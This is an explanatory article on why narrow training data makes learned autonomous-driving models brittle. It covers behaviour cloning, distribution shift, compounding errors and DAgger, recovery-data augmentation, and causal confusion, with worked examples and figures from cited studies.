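# Narrow training data in learned driving models: how dataset breadth affects brittleness

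## What is a learned driving model, and when is its training data narrow?

A learned driving model is a neural network trained on recorded or simulated driving to perceive the road, predict what other road users will do, or plan the car's path. Robotaxi companies, carmakers and university groups build these models, and what a model can handle depends heavily on the examples it learned from. A model is brittle if it drives well in familiar situations but fails when the situation changes, sometimes only slightly. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, trace brittleness partly to datasets that cover too small a range of driving. This can be hard to recognize, because a dataset can be huge and still narrow, or broad in one respect and narrow in another.

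### From separate modules to one network

The conventional design splits driving into modules. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of objects, lanes and signals. Prediction estimates where other cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and speed for the ego vehicle (the car the model drives), and a controller converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands.

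A driving system can use machine learning for perception, prediction or planning. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards learning-based planning* that machine learning had already replaced hand-written methods in perception and prediction, while planners were slower to change.

An end-to-end model joins the stages into one trained system that maps sensor input to a planned path, or directly to steering and speed. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why engineers want this with the example of a ball rolling into the road. On a residential street, the car should slow down because a child may follow the ball. On a motorway, hard braking may cause a rear-end collision, and hitting the ball may be the smaller risk. In a modular system, engineers have to add "ball" to the list of detectable objects and tell the planner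 how much a ball matters on each kind of road. An end-to-end model could in principle learn the distinction from examples, if they exist.

The term can also cover networks with internal structure. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) include models that draw a map or detect objects as intermediate steps, as long as training couples those steps to the final plan.

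### Behaviour cloning

Most end-to-end models learn by imitating demonstrations, which are recorded stretches of driving by a human or by a simulator's expert program. The expert program needs no cameras because it can read the exact position of every object from the simulator. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on demonstrations, in which the network is trained to reproduce the driver's actions from the recorded observations.

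Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write the dataset as $N$ triples $(o_i, c_i, a_i)$. The observation $o_i$ is a camera image together with the car's current speed. The command $c_i$ is a navigation instruction such as "take the next right", which the model needs because the same view of a junction can call for different actions. The action $a_i$ is what the demonstrator did with the controls. Training searches for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the summed difference between the model's action and the demonstrated one:

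$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi(o_i, c_i; \theta),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the driving model and $\ell$ measures the size of the disagreement, such as the squared or absolute difference between two steering angles. Many newer models output a path for the next few seconds instead of a steering angle, but the same principle applies.

Two features of this formula matter for everything that follows. Each recorded moment adds one term, so situations that fill the dataset also fill the sum, and a situation that nobody recorded adds nothing. The formula also contains no term for consequences. A steering error of two degrees costs the same on an empty road as beside a cyclist, unless the engineers reweight the data. (Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward, does deal with consequences, but it needs a simulator or a great many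 real mistakes. Guan and colleagues still describe behaviour cloning as the most scalable source of training signal, since logs of human driving are plentiful.)

### Training distribution, coverage and the long tail

The training distribution is the mix of situations in the training data, including how often each occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between that mix and the situations the car encounters in use. For example, moving a model from a city with 5% rainy days to one with 40% causes a shift even if its training data include rain. A situation is out-of-distribution when the training data contain few or no examples of it.

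Coverage is the extent to which training data represent the range of situations a model meets in use. A dataset is therefore narrow only relative to an intended use. A shuttle that runs by day on one campus, for example, does not need night scenes in its training data. Abbaspour and colleagues call this idea "completeness", a term they take from ISO/PAS 8800, an industry specification for AI safety in road vehicles. Their example of an incomplete dataset is one without night scenes for a system meant to drive at night.

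Full coverage is hard because driving has a long tail of situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of it. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) lists road construction, a child running into the road, an accident ahead and a driver on the wrong side. For *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a team at Waymo, the robotaxi company, searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for difficult cases. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers accepted about 30% of that, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total. The figure depends on Waymo's criteria for what counts as long-tail, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude.

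### Two ways to test a driving model

Open-loop evaluation compares a model's planned path with a recorded drive, without letting the model drive. The recording determines both what the ego vehicle sees and how other road users move, according to *DriveE2E* (2025). In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives, usually in simulation, and its actions change what it sees next. Typically, an algorithm also controls the other road users so that they can react to the model's driving.

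Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results for the same model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model plans one second ahead, and its plan always ends 17 cm to the right of where the human driver went. In an open-loop test, the recording puts the car back on the human's path before every new plan, so the error stays at 17 cm however long the test runs, which looks like a good score. In a closed-loop test, the car actually moves 17 cm to the right, plans again from there, and moves another 17 cm. A car 1.8 m wide that starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm to spare on each side, so it reaches the lane marking after five seconds.

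Suppose a second model misses by 17 cm to the right, then 17 cm to the left, and so on. Its average open-loop error is the same as the first model's, but in the closed loop it only wobbles. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about steering errors, which may be harmless if they are uncorrelated noise but end in a crash if they have a lasting bias to one side.

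Open-loop scoring can also penalize good plans. If the human driver waited behind a parked van, a model that planned to pass it safely loses marks. Closed-loop tests avoid this problem but, as Guan and colleagues note, they introduce the simulator's flaws, such as unrealistic images or traffic.

Four tools come up repeatedly in this field.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues built CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving in which a model can drive in a closed loop through rendered streets with traffic and pedestrians. The first release had only two towns, with 2.9 km of road for training and 1.4 km for testing, under 18 combinations of weather and light. Current versions offer more, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses six towns.

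nuScenes is a set of 1,000 real scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, which Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, published with camera, lidar and radar data. They designed it for detecting and tracking objects, and other researchers later adopted it for open-loop tests of planning.

nuPlan, the work of Karnchanachari and colleagues, contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It comes with a simulator that can replay the recordings or let a planner depart from them, so it supports both open-loop and closed-loop tests.

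NAVSIM takes a middle course and reuses about 120 hours of nuPlan's recordings. As *NAVSIM* (2024) describes, the model receives real sensor data once and produces a four-second plan that it can't revise. A simple simulation then carries out the plan, and the other road users don't react to it. The plan's PDM score runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. A scene scores zero if the car hits another road user or leaves the drivable area. Otherwise, its score is a weighted average of progress (weight 5), time to collision (5) and comfort (2).

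### The ways in which a dataset can be narrow

Geographic narrowness is the easiest kind to see. NAVSIM draws on four cities, but Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, count 73.9% of its training scenes in Las Vegas and only 6.1% in Singapore, the one city of the four that drives on the left. Places differ in their road markings, vegetation and buildings, and also in their driving habits. Karnchanachari and colleagues mention double parking in Boston and a Pittsburgh custom about who goes first at left turns. To find out whether a model copes with new places, researchers use a geographic split, a division of a dataset in which no test location appears in the training data. An ordinary split may put one drive down a street in the training data and another drive down the same street in the test data.

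Weather and light vary separately from place. In nuScenes, 19.4% of the annotated frames show rain and 11.6% show night. nuPlan excludes night and heavy rain because they would have degraded the automatic system that labels objects in the recordings. Combinations of conditions are rarer. If rain and darkness occurred independently in nuScenes, about 2% of the frames would show both, or some seven minutes of driving. A more specific combination, such as a left turn past a construction site on a rainy night, might not occur at all.

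Driving data covers manoeuvres unevenly because some are much more common than others in everyday driving. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. In most of those scenes, a car could keep its current speed and heading. To address this, NAVSIM excludes scenes in which a car that held its speed and heading would score above 0.8. It also excludes scenes in which the human driver's path scored below 0.8, on the grounds that the labels were probably wrong or that no acceptable solution existed.

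Road users and objects follow the same pattern, but more extremely. Caesar and colleagues distinguish 23 object classes in nuScenes, and the most common class has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the rarest. Some things have no class in most datasets. Xu and colleagues include a flock of birds and a falling scooter among their long-tail scenes, and one of their 11 categories covers animals, furniture and other things that do not belong on a road.

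A dataset can also be narrow in its sensor setup, which is easy to overlook. Two small electric cars of the same model, with identical sensor layouts, recorded all of nuScenes, so every image comes from one of six camera positions at fixed heights and angles. None of the images show a street from the cab of a lorry. Collecting data in more cities with the same two cars would not add any new camera positions.

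The last kind of narrowness is the absence of recoveries from mistakes. Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their demonstrations contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb and steering back. Tampuu and colleagues point out that a model trained only on such driving has never been shown how to recover when it drifts, like the first model in the lane example above. Collecting more good driving helps little, because good drivers rarely drift; nuPlan's drivers, for instance, had instructions to drive naturally and safely. Researchers can create the missing examples by briefly pushing the steering off course and recording how the demonstrator corrects it. This does no harm in a simulator, but Tampuu and colleagues warn that it may be too dangerous on real roads.

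Dataset makers most often quote the number of hours, which reflects none of these properties. nuPlan is more than 200 times as long as nuScenes, which has 5.5 hours, but of the two, only nuScenes includes night driving. The public dataset of Xu and colleagues has about 12 hours, all selected for rarity. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) introduced a much larger dataset, ONE-Drive, with over 4 million demonstrations and about 30,000 hours.

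Breadth tends to increase with hours of driving, since a fleet that drives longer encounters more situations, but the two grow at different rates. Codevilla and colleagues argue in their 2019 paper that most real driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so as a dataset grows, its diversity may not keep up with the number of ordinary examples. If 0.03% of driving belongs to the long tail, as Waymo's figure suggests, an extra hour on the road adds about one second of long-tail driving.

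## Why does narrow training data make a driving model brittle?

Narrow data makes a driving model brittle in three ways. Common situations dominate the average error that training minimizes, so rare ones have little influence on what the model learns. Other situations are missing from the data, so training never corrects what the model does in them. Finally, the model's small mistakes take the car to places where no demonstrator drove, so it has no example to follow.

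### Common situations dominate the average

Grouping the terms of the behaviour-cloning loss by type of situation makes the role of frequency easier to see. If $p_k$ is the share of the training data that belongs to type $k$, and $\ell_k(\theta)$ is the model's average error on that type, the average loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_k p_k\, \ell_k(\theta)$$

Suppose the data contain only ordinary scenes and road closures, and a model errs on 1% of the ordinary scenes and 50% of the closures. If closures are 0.1% of the data, the average error is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 50%, or about 1.05%. An engineer who saw only this average would hardly notice that the model fails at half the closures. In a city where closures make up 10% of scenes, the same model's average error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

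The same arithmetic applies to training. Halving the error on closures, from 50% to 25%, lowers the average by only 0.025 percentage points. The loss falls just as much if the error on ordinary scenes drops from 1% to 0.975%, which is usually easier to achieve because ordinary scenes supply 999 times as many examples.

Frequency also matters at each step of training. A network learns from small random batches of examples and adjusts its parameters after each batch. Codevilla and colleagues used batches of 120 in their 2019 study of behaviour cloning. If closures made up 0.1% of the data, about 89% of such batches would contain no closures and would adjust the network for ordinary driving alone.

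A network with enough capacity can fit both ordinary scenes and road closures without trading one off against the other. But if it has seen only a handful of closures, it may memorize those particular cones and barriers, then fail at the next closure because it looks different.

ALVINN, one of the first driving networks, was prone to an extreme form of the problem. Dean Pomerleau built it at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, and it learned to steer a van by watching a person drive. Pomerleau explained in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) that a long straight stretch of road gave the network so many similar images in a row that it would "forget" what it had learned about curves and steer straight ahead everywhere.

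Engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA had to deal with the same bias 25 years later. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, raised the proportion of frames from curves in their training data so that the network would not lean towards driving straight. The imbalance persists in newer models too. Seong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models*, trace weak behaviour in dangerous situations to demonstrations that consist mostly of routine driving without collisions. (Repetition can also teach a model misleading cues, as in the inertia problem, where a stopped car fails to set off again.)

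### Missing situations and the limits of reweighting

An obvious remedy is to make rare examples count for more. Importance weighting does this by multiplying the error on each example by the ratio of how often its type occurs in use to how often it occurs in training. If $q_k$ is the frequency in use, the weight is $w_k = q_k / p_k$, and the training frequencies cancel:

$$\sum_k p_k\, \frac{q_k}{p_k}\, \ell_k(\theta) = \sum_k q_k\, \ell_k(\theta)$$

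In the road-closure example, each closure gets a weight of 100 and each ordinary scene a weight of about 0.9. The weighted training error is then 5.9%, the same as the error in the city with many closures.

Large weights make this estimate noisy. A dataset of 10,000 scenes with closures at 0.1% contains ten closures. If the model's true failure rate at closures is 50%, it will often fail at anywhere from three to seven of those ten, depending on which closures the cars recorded. The weighted error would then be between 3.9% and 7.9%. With 1,000 closures, the weighted error would usually stay within about 0.3 percentage points of 5.9%.

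Training on such weights has the same weakness, since the network fits the peculiarities of ten scenes. If the human driver made a mistake in one of them, that mistake counts as much as 111 ordinary scenes. The weights also lose their effect once the network reproduces all ten demonstrations exactly, because the error on those scenes is then zero at any weight.

When a situation never occurs in the training data, $p_k$ is zero and there is no example to multiply. Two models with the same training loss can then behave quite differently in that situation, depending on how each extends the patterns it learned elsewhere, and partly on chance. Codevilla and colleagues found that their models' performance in new conditions varied considerably with the parameters' random starting values and the order of the training examples. They attribute this variation to training treating successive moments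 of one drive as independent, but it is also consistent with the demonstrations leaving much of a model's behaviour undetermined.

Pomerleau trained the first version of ALVINN on 1,200 simulated road images (*ALVINN*, 1989). When all the roads had the same width, the network's internal units became templates for whole roads. When the widths varied, a typical unit responded only to the left edge of the road and worked together with others that responded to the right edge. Pomerleau compared the networks' internal weights, not their driving. Still, edge detectors can work on a road of any width, while a template for one width would not necessarily fit another.

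The later version of ALVINN learned from a few minutes of live driving, and gaps in that training data affected its steering. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1992) reports that the network saw few or no passing cars in a typical four-minute training run and could steer erratically when one appeared later. Pomerleau modeled what such rare scenes look like and added artificial examples to the training set, a method that works only for situations somebody has thought of. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

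### The same label can hide different data

Importance weighting also assumes that road closures in the training data resemble those in use. If they look different, the weights correct how often closures appear in training but not what they look like. The best-known evidence of this mismatch comes from object recognition.

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros measured how much accuracy an image classifier loses when tested on the same kind of object in a different dataset. They first took 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets and trained a classifier to name the dataset each image came from. The best classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% for chance. Even with only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for chance. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, another had many racing cars, and in a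 third, small objects often hid part of the car.

In the main experiment, they trained a car classifier on each of six datasets, using 500 images with cars and 2,000 without, and tested each classifier on all six. They scored the results by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with cars above images without them. The mean score was 53.4% on test images from a classifier's own dataset and 27.5% on images from the others.

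The loss varied widely between datasets. Classifiers trained on MSRC, a small collection, fell from 68.4% on their own dataset to 26.8% on the others, while those trained on PASCAL VOC, which shows cars from less standard angles, fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%. Figures for single datasets also depend on how hard each test is. In a parallel experiment on recognizing people, classifiers trained on the large ImageNet dataset scored 20.7% on ImageNet and 33.9% on the other datasets, because some of the other tests were much easier. The two overall means for cars don't have this problem, because each uses every dataset as a test equally often.

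Torralba and Efros also tested car detectors with background images, which contain no cars, from all six datasets instead of only the detector's own. Scores for three of the datasets fell by 16% to 20%, so those detectors had scored well partly because they had only a limited range of things to tell apart from a car. A driving dataset recorded on clean, well-marked streets may have the same weakness, because it contains few examples from which a detector can learn to reject things that merely resemble a pedestrian or a traffic cone.

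Torralba and Efros also estimated that, on the PASCAL test, one car image from another dataset, LabelMe, improved the classifier about as much as 0.26 of a PASCAL image. Because scores rose only with the logarithm of the number of examples, modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL images would have taken roughly 50,000 LabelMe images.

Torralba and Efros raise the objection against their own argument that the algorithms may be at fault rather than the data, since people also learn to see in limited surroundings yet recognize a car in a foreign city. They reply that if every car in a dataset is a racing car seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm could conclude that a family saloon seen from the side is a car too. Both points apply to driving models, but the paper's numbers do not, because the classifiers of 2011 relied on hand-designed image features, whereas modern networks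 learn their features.

### Small errors lead to unfamiliar positions

A model can be brittle even when its training data perfectly matches the roads and weather of everyday use, if that data lacks examples of recovering from mistakes. When such a model drifts half a metre to one side, it reaches a position missing from its training data, even though the data includes similar streets, light and traffic.

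Pomerleau had foreseen this in 1989. The first ALVINN learned to steer from simulated images that showed the road from many positions and angles, and it drove a van along a 400-metre path through woodland at half a metre per second. Pomerleau wanted to replace the simulation with live human driving, but warned that the network would then also need examples of how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake.

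The 1991 version creates those examples in software. For each camera image, the program makes 14 more in which the van appears shifted left or right in steps of 25 cm, up to 1.75 m. To keep the perspective correct, it moves pixels near the bottom of the image, which show the road close to the van, further than those near the top. It then adjusts the steering direction for each new image to allow for the shift, so that the model learns to recover from being off course.

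Pomerleau also had to stop the network from forgetting how to handle curves during a long straight stretch, so he used a buffer of 200 training images. In each cycle, 15 new images (the original and its shifted copies) replaced 15 old ones. Ten of the old images removed were those on which the network made the smallest errors, usually views of straight road. The buffer therefore contained a larger share of difficult scenes than the drive did.

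The program picks the other five at random. Otherwise the buffer would slowly fill with images from moments when the human driver briefly steered wrongly, since the network can never learn to predict those. Heavy importance weights carry the same risk.

Training took about five minutes while a person drove at 4 miles per hour. Afterwards, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road outside its training data. But Pomerleau trained a separate network for each kind of road, such as a dirt track, a bicycle path or a two-lane highway. The shifted images gave each network examples of a wide range of positions, all on one type of road.

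### How fast errors can grow

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how badly such errors can compound. Suppose a drive has $T$ steps, and each step is scored from 0 (good) to 1 (bad). Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the model's action differs from the expert's, measured in situations that the expert reaches.

Until the model makes its first mistake, the car is exactly where the expert would have taken it, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most $\varepsilon$. After that, the car may be somewhere unfamiliar. In the worst case, the model chooses wrongly at every remaining step. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs up to $T - t + 1$, and adding up all the steps gives

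$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2 \varepsilon$$

Ross and Bagnell's theorem uses the simpler expression on the right. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, it limits the extra cost to 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be at most $T\varepsilon = 0.1$, a hundred times less. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the linear bound to 0.2 and quadruples the quadratic bound to 40.

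The quadratic bound describes a worst case, and most drives will go better, but in some tasks the cost really does grow this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the condition for a better bound. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the model itself reaches, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The figure of 0.1 assumes that $u$ is 1.

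On a wide, empty road, $u$ is small because a good driver soon corrects the error. If one wrong action causes a crash that no later driving can undo, $u$ may be as large as the number of steps left, and the linear bound is no better than the quadratic one. A model with low error in open-loop evaluation can have either kind of growth.

### Letting the model drive and asking the expert

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to achieve a low error rate in the situations the model itself reaches. The expert drives first, and a model trains on the recording. Then the model drives, and the expert supplies the correct action for every situation the model reaches. The algorithm adds these pairs to the dataset, trains a new model on all the data, and repeats the process. Finally, it selects the model that performs best in validation.

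DAgger broadens the dataset where the current model needs it. If the model tends to run wide in left-hand bends, the next batch will contain many views from the outside of those bends, each labelled with the steering that brings the car back. The expert can also control the car part of the time in early rounds, so that a weak model does not fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach.

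Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that a kart can fall off. The model received a 25 × 19 pixel version of the screen and adjusted the steering five times a second. With ordinary behaviour cloning, more laps from the human expert did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were much alike and none showed how to recover from an error. DAgger collected one lap, or about 1,000 examples, in each round. The kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

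In a second test, with the game Super Mario Bros., the demonstrations used for behaviour cloning had a different gap. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so no demonstration began with Mario pressed against one. The model sometimes got stuck in that position. More demonstrations from the same expert did not help, but models trained with DAgger learned to get free after getting stuck in earlier rounds.

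In both games, extra data helped only when it came from new situations. But neither game closely resembles city traffic, and the method is awkward to use on real roads. A partly trained model has to drive the car and make mistakes, while a person supplies the correct steering commands without controlling the car. A simulator with an expert program avoids both problems.

### Creating recoveries from recorded driving

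Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA avoided the danger by returning to Pomerleau's idea with better equipment. They mounted three cameras behind the windscreen. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the project, explains that the left and right cameras recorded what the centre camera would have seen if the car had been further to that side. The network could therefore learn from off-centre views while a person drove normally in the middle of the lane.

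Software simulated views from positions between the cameras and from a car pointed slightly in the wrong direction. For each image, it calculated the steering that would return the car to the right position and heading within two seconds. The shifts and rotations were random, with twice the spread the engineers had measured in human driving. To redraw a scene from a new position, the software treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and trees. According to Bojarski and colleagues, this distortion caused little trouble in training.

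After training on about 72 hours of driving, the car could steer itself roughly 98% of the time on a typical trip in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, the duration used in the simulator, a person had to take over once every five minutes.

Side cameras fill one gap in the data by showing the network what the lane looks like from the wrong position, and the right response can be calculated from geometry. They do not show what happens when the car approaches a crossing too fast or when another driver reacts to its drifting, and no simple formula gives the correct action in those cases.

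In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that plain behaviour cloning on 30 million examples was not enough for complex driving. They then added perturbed versions of the expert's trajectories to the training data, and terms to the loss that penalize undesirable events and reward progress. Their model, built at Waymo, plans from the output of a perception system instead of from camera images, so they could displace the car without redrawing a photograph.

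The two additions depend on each other. A collision penalty has little effect if all the training examples show a competent driver nowhere near a collision, and the perturbed trajectories supply situations where the penalty matters. A perturbed trajectory may be a poor example to imitate, but the penalties let the model learn from it anyway. Bansal and colleagues report ablation experiments, in which they removed their changes one at a time, as evidence that each was important. They also let the model drive a real car.

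By 2019, Codevilla and colleagues considered that this kind of augmentation could deal with drifting in practice, and turned to other limits of behaviour cloning. Drifting is the easiest gap to fill artificially because a computer can generate the view from a displaced car using any recording, but moving the camera won't produce an unfamiliar kind of road closure.

### Does the error have to grow quadratically?

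The quadratic bound holds the error rate $\varepsilon$ fixed as the drive gets longer. But longer demonstrations contain more examples to learn from, so $\varepsilon$ may fall. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) therefore examine how the loss in performance depends on the number $n$ of complete demonstrations, and conclude that quadratic growth is not inevitable.

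Their main result needs four conditions:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the model according to how low a probability it gave to the expert's action.
- The expert is deterministic and always does the same thing in the same situation.
- The expert's behaviour is one that the network is able to represent.
- The network uses the same parameters at every step of the drive.

If $J$ now stands for total reward instead of cost, $R$ for the largest total reward that a drive can earn, and $|\Pi|$ for the number of policies (ways of driving) that the model can choose from, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the shortfall of the learned policy $\hat{\pi}$ against the expert $\pi^*$ is

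$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The number of steps affects this formula only through $R$. If each step can earn up to one point, $R$ equals the number of steps, and the shortfall grows linearly with that number.

The proof counts whole drives instead of single steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model disagrees with the expert at least once during a drive. Until the first disagreement, both take the car through the same situations, so $\rho$ is the same whether the expert or the model is driving. Performance on the demonstrations thus limits how often the model's own drives can go wrong, and a drive that goes wrong loses at most $R$.

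In the earlier example, with 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001 per step, $\rho$ is at most 0.1, so the shortfall is at most 100 × 0.1 = 10. If the drive doubles to 200 steps and the error rate per step stays fixed, the quadratic bound rises to 40. Under the conditions of Foster and colleagues, the same number of demonstrations, each twice as long, still keeps $\rho$ to at most 0.1, so the bound is 200 × 0.1 = 20.

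Foster and colleagues also proved that under these conditions no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on behaviour cloning for every task. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they confirmed that the shortfall, scaled for task length, did not grow as the task got longer.

Driving meets some of the conditions better than others. Almost every driving network uses the same parameters throughout a drive, but many do not use the logarithmic loss. For example, Bojarski and colleagues minimized squared steering error, and Codevilla and colleagues minimized absolute error. Human drivers are not deterministic, since the same person may wait behind a parked van one day and pass it the next. Foster and colleagues prove that for such experts, the number of demonstrations needed can, in the worst case, again grow with the square of the number of steps.

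The condition that the network can represent the expert is also doubtful. A simulator's expert program may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry, a decision that a model with only camera images cannot reproduce. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not account for such mismatches, and they expect interactive methods to have benefits in practice. Their guarantee also applies only in the environment where the expert drove, so it does not cover a city with different roads.

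Seong and colleagues describe compounding errors in closed-loop driving, even though their model trains with the logarithmic loss and predicts the movements of all road users by choosing from a fixed vocabulary of short motions. They respond with a second round of training by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several continuations of the same recorded scene and receives a penalty for any that contains a collision. Unlike self-play, which uses no demonstrations, this method also penalizes the model for moving too far from the human-like behaviour it has already learned.

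With a tenth of the original training data, the extra training reduced collisions by more than 40%. The model had practised recovering from its own mistakes, which the human drivers in the recordings had rarely needed to do. Every practice run still started from a recorded scene, so the model did not practise handling road closures that the recordings lacked.

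## What misleading cues does a model learn from repetitive driving?

A driving model can reproduce its demonstrations almost perfectly by relying on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in the training data but do not cause it. Repetitive driving contains many such cues because the same things keep occurring together. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists three that learned planners pick up: the expert's previous action, the car's own motion, and the target point for navigation. A familiar location can also act as a shortcut if the model has memorized what drivers did there.

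### When two cues always occur together

Suppose that in every demonstration of braking, a pedestrian is ahead ($x_1 = 1$) and a brake light on the dashboard is lit ($x_2 = 1$). At all other moments, both values are 0. A very simple model computes its braking command as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{a} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The correct output is 1 when the driver brakes and 0 otherwise, so the training error is zero for any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. With weights of 1 and 0, the model brakes for pedestrians. If the weights are 0 and 1, it brakes only when the light is on, that is, when the car is already braking. Another thousand hours of driving in which the cues coincide would still give both models zero error.

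*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses a dashboard brake light to explain causal confusion, in which a model mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for the cause of that action. In the paper's example, the model drives better when the dashboard is masked, even though it has less information.

A real brake light comes on just after the driver brakes, so the light doesn't match the braking perfectly, but a model that relies on this shortcut can still score very well. For example, a recording might have ten frames per second and show the driver braking once a minute, for two seconds. A model that repeats the driver's previous action would be wrong in only two of the 600 frames each minute, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it would be right 99.7% of the time. A model that looks for pedestrians would have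 to make fewer than two mistakes a minute to beat it.

The shortcut of repeating the previous action scores just as well on held-out recordings, because the previous action in those recordings also comes from a human driver. Once the model drives, the previous action is its own. It starts without braking, so it keeps repeating that action and never brakes.

De Haan and colleagues demonstrated this with two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without an indicator of the expert's previous action, which in the games was a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network with the indicator played worse despite its lower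 validation error.

They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without them, but it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other model. The margins around both averages are wide, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Finding the true cause by experiment

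According to *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026), training data statistics alone are not enough to distinguish a misleading cue from the true cause if the cue accompanies the cause in every environment in the data. The paper therefore uses physics to judge which parts of a scene can matter, and flags any other parts that a planner relies on heavily. This method finds shortcuts in a trained model but does not remove them.

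De Haan and colleagues obtain the missing information by experiment. If an observation consists of $n$ separate factors, each of which may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, there are $2^n$ possible combinations of causes. They train one network on all of these combinations by hiding a random subset of the factors each time and including in the input which factors are visible. They then either let the network act with different subsets and use the total reward to estimate which factors are causes, or ask the expert for the correct action in the situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets.

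On the two control tasks, tens of trial runs closed most of the gap between the networks with and without the misleading cue. The method also needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger, which took hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other.

De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their remedy only in simple synthetic settings, and city driving is much harder. The method needs observations that split neatly into separate factors, and it performed worse when they deliberately mixed the factors together. For the Atari games, a second network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, and asking the expert did not work there. The trial runs would also involve driving with models that rely on the wrong cues, so a developer would need a good simulator.

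### A hundred hours in one town

In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues looked for the problem in more realistic driving. They recorded over 400 hours of an expert program driving in CARLA and kept 100 hours after removing simulator failures and duplicates. The resulting dataset, CARLA100, has plenty of traffic, with 30 to 70 vehicles and 50 to 100 pedestrians in town during each drive. But it has only four kinds of weather and one town with 2.9 km of road. At an average of 15 km/h, a car would cover 1,500 km in 100 hours and drive each stretch of road about 500 times. The expert also never overtook or changed lanes.

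To test their models, the researchers designed NoCrash, a closed-loop benchmark with 25 routes at each of three levels of traffic. A run succeeds if the car reaches its destination in time without a significant collision. Running a red light does not count as a failure unless it leads to a crash.

After training on 10 hours of data, the driving model CILRS completed 97% of runs in empty streets, 83% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic under training conditions. In a new town with new weather, it completed 90%, 56% and 24%. Traffic mattered more than scenery, since going from empty streets to dense traffic in the familiar town lowered the completion rate by 55 percentage points, while changing the town and weather lowered it by only 7 points in empty streets.

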